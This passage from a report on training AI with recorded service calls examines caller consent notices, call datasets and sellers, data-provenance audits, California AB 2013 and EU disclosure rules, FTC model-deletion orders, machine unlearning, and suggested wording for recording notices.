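The redaction makes it harder to check later whether callers gave permission. To protect callers, Dao and colleagues removed names and account numbers, as well as dates, locations and organisation names when their software detected them. A developer would need the dates, locations and organisation names to find out which notice a business was playing at the time and which state's law applied. The publisher could have avoided this problem by keeping a separate record of the date, state and notice wording for each call, and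 showing it to serious users under a confidentiality agreement.

*INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) published a smaller, better-documented set of 50 call transcripts. They come from more than 20,000 calls that a voice agent made to insurance companies in early 2025 to check patients' drug benefits for a health system. The health system reviewed and approved each of the 50 transcripts before publication. The paper also cites standard notices along the lines of "this call may be recorded for quality assurance", which the insurers' employees heard.

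The health system's approval is good evidence for its own side of the call. The notice is weaker evidence, because telling employees that a call may be recorded for quality doesn't tell them that researchers may publish the transcript. The 50 transcripts also don't show the full use of the archive. Kulkarni and colleagues used the unreleased calls to describe typical conversations, for instance when setting up the software that wrote 1,000 synthetic ones. A provenance record for the synthetic calls should therefore mention the whole archive.

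Vendors that use their own clients' calls can check permission more easily than later buyers can. For *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025), Dialpad collected transcripts from 20 client companies during November 2024, anonymised them with Google's software and used Gemini to turn them into 27,500 examples, 8,000 of them for training. Dialpad could look up each client's contract, although the contract wouldn't show what the callers had agreed to.

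Buyers of call recordings often start with little information about their origin. Defined.ai's listing *American English Call Center* offers "live, non-simulated" conversations with the two speakers on separate channels, but gives the amount as 13,000 hours in one place and 16,000 in another. It doesn't mention the callers' permission. Datarade's *Customer Service Call Dataset [Multisector]* advertises 350,000 calls a month, with one-off purchases starting at $5,000 before a discount, and includes language-model training among the suggested uses. A seller may provide more paperwork on request. A careful buyer would ask for the notice wording and a sample of the call logs before paying, because a general promise that the seller had all necessary rights doesn't show which state or date each call came from.

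### What audits of speech data have found

Even researchers who document their sources carefully often can't trace permission to individual speakers. In *CANDOR*, Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026) combined 61 speech collections in 17 languages to study dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological injury or disease. They recorded each collection's licence and chain of custody, but hold participants' consent records for only a few of the collections.

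The number of collections with open licences was a poor guide to how much speech could be shared. Of the 31 collections with dysarthric speakers, 29% had open licences, but these held only 8.2% of the hours of speech. Muller and colleagues also had to exclude duplicate recordings and an unofficial copy of a student project. These were mostly research collections, some of them well known, so an archive assembled from several outsourcing companies is unlikely to have fewer such problems.

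Information about origin also disappears as people repackage data. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) traced widely used training sets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source material carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who reads only the final licence could easily miss a restriction on the source material. The problem is worse with service calls, because the caller's permission was never in a licence.

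### What developers have to disclose

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, first due on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers systems released since 2022, has no minimum company size, and can require a new summary when a developer materially changes a system by fine-tuning it. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own calls might therefore count as a developer.

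The law applies to systems made available to the public, and Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* reports that the law's sponsor wanted to help consumers judge whether to trust an AI system. A voice agent is probably available to the public if anyone in California can talk to it by phone. But the wording leaves room for dispute, and a vendor could argue that its agent isn't available to the public because it sells only to businesses.

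*California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, AGORA's copy of the current text, lists 12 things a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, how the developer cleaned them and when the data were collected. None of them is about what people were told or whether they consented.

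A vendor might satisfy the law by stating that it trained on "conversations from clients' contact centres, 2020 to 2026, including personal information". That would reveal that it used service calls, but not which businesses supplied them. The developer might be able to disclose even less. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define a "high-level" summary. The law firm ECJ warns that if a bare list of sources is enough, a developer that bought several datasets through a broker might have to disclose very little, although it thinks a single collective summary arguably defeats the law's purpose. OpenAI's published summary, as Popular AI describes it, uses broad groups such as data from partnerships. That group could include a purchased archive of bank calls without anyone outside the company knowing.

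xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, argues that the law violates its right to free speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement, but only for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, developers must separately describe public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data. A large developer that bought service calls would have to report them as private data, though it could describe a little-known dataset in general terms. A model built only to transcribe speech normally falls outside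 the rule. So does a company that fine-tunes someone else's model with relatively little computing power, as most businesses with their own voice agents probably do.

California's law is the more likely of the two to reveal that an ordinary voice agent was trained on service calls. A caller would still need to know which developer's website to check, and neither summary would show whether her own call was included.

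### When permission fails

If a company had no right to use some recordings, the FTC can sometimes make it delete models trained on them as well as the audio. In 2023 the agency and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to fully honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon had said it kept the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. It agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings, and stop creating or improving products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete. The order did not require Amazon to delete the speech models it had already trained.

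The FTC went further the same day, requiring Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from customers' videos that its workers had unlawfully reviewed. That December, it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial-recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct outside companies to do the same. A similar order would matter a great deal for service calls because a vendor often holds the model and copies of the recordings.

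These were settlements over particular conduct, so they don't mean that every vague notice puts a model at risk. The FTC would first have to show that training on the calls was unfair or deceptive. But the origin of the recordings affects how much a company could lose. If the retailer in the example trained one model on the 80,000 agreed calls and another on the rest, an order about the old calls might not affect the first model. If it trained a single model on all the calls, it would have no model built only from agreed calls to keep using.

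Removing a single caller's influence from a trained model is technically harder than deleting the whole model. During training, every batch of calls slightly changes the same set of numbers, and each change depends on the ones before it. No part of the finished model contains just one caller's contribution, so the company can't cut it out. The sure way to remove it is to train the model again without her calls.

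In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed preparing for this by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If the retailer divided its 80,000 calls into 20 equal parts and kept all of one customer's calls together, it could remove her three calls by retraining one model on 3,997 calls instead of a single model on 79,997. But each model learns from less data, so the combined system may perform worse.

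Cheaper methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The company then has to show that the adjustment worked, and a weak test could miss traces of the caller that remain in the model.

Published data can also spread beyond the publisher's control. A page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, contains about 3,240 rows taken from the CallCenterEN publisher's transcripts, with added columns such as the speakers' inferred roles. If a caller recognised her conversation and the original publisher agreed to delete it, it could remain in a copy like this. One column gives the number of turns spoken by automated menus, so some transcripts may by chance still include the recording notice.

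### Notices for future calls

The table compares four wordings a business could play on future calls by whether each would cover the five uses of a recording under the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, the wording would matter much less.

| Wording | Coaching staff | Automated scoring | Business's own agent | Vendor's products | Sale to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For quality" | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No | No |
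| CallSphere: automated assistant, "recorded for quality and training" | Yes | Probably | Arguably | No | No |
| 8x8: company and outside vendors, AI, "improvement of products and services" | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Specific notice with a choice (below) | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No |

CallSphere, which sells AI receptionists, has its software introduce itself as the business's automated assistant before it mentions recording. Its founder, Sagar Shankaran, believes this satisfies all-party consent. The introduction makes "training" a little clearer, because a caller who knows she is talking to a machine may assume the company will train that machine. But it names the business and not CallSphere, so it does little for a caller who objects to an unannounced vendor.

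The longer notice from 8x8 mentions outside vendors and AI, which should make it much harder for a caller to claim not to have known anyone else was involved. Its weak point is the phrase about improving products and services, which doesn't specify whose. 8x8 also advises companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether vendors train their own AI on calls, but a caller may never have seen the privacy notice.

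A business could be more specific in about the same time. It could say, "We record calls to coach our staff and to train the AI that answers our phones. Our supplier stores them but may not use them for its own products. To keep your call out of AI training, press 2." This has 39 words, compared with 36 in 8x8's version, and gives the caller a choice as well as information. In Europe, a business that relied on consent would need callers to press a key to agree and would also have to tell them where to find the rest of the privacy information.

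The notice has to be true. Fisher Phillips recommends amending vendor contracts so that vendors may use the data only for the business's own purposes. Without such a term, the shop couldn't honestly play the notice's sentence about its supplier.

None of the four wordings covers a sale to an outside developer. To sell its calls, a business would have to tell customers something like "we may sell this recording to companies that build AI", and few would want to say that at the start of a call. Fisher's recruiters could be open about building technology from people's voices because they were paying for the calls.
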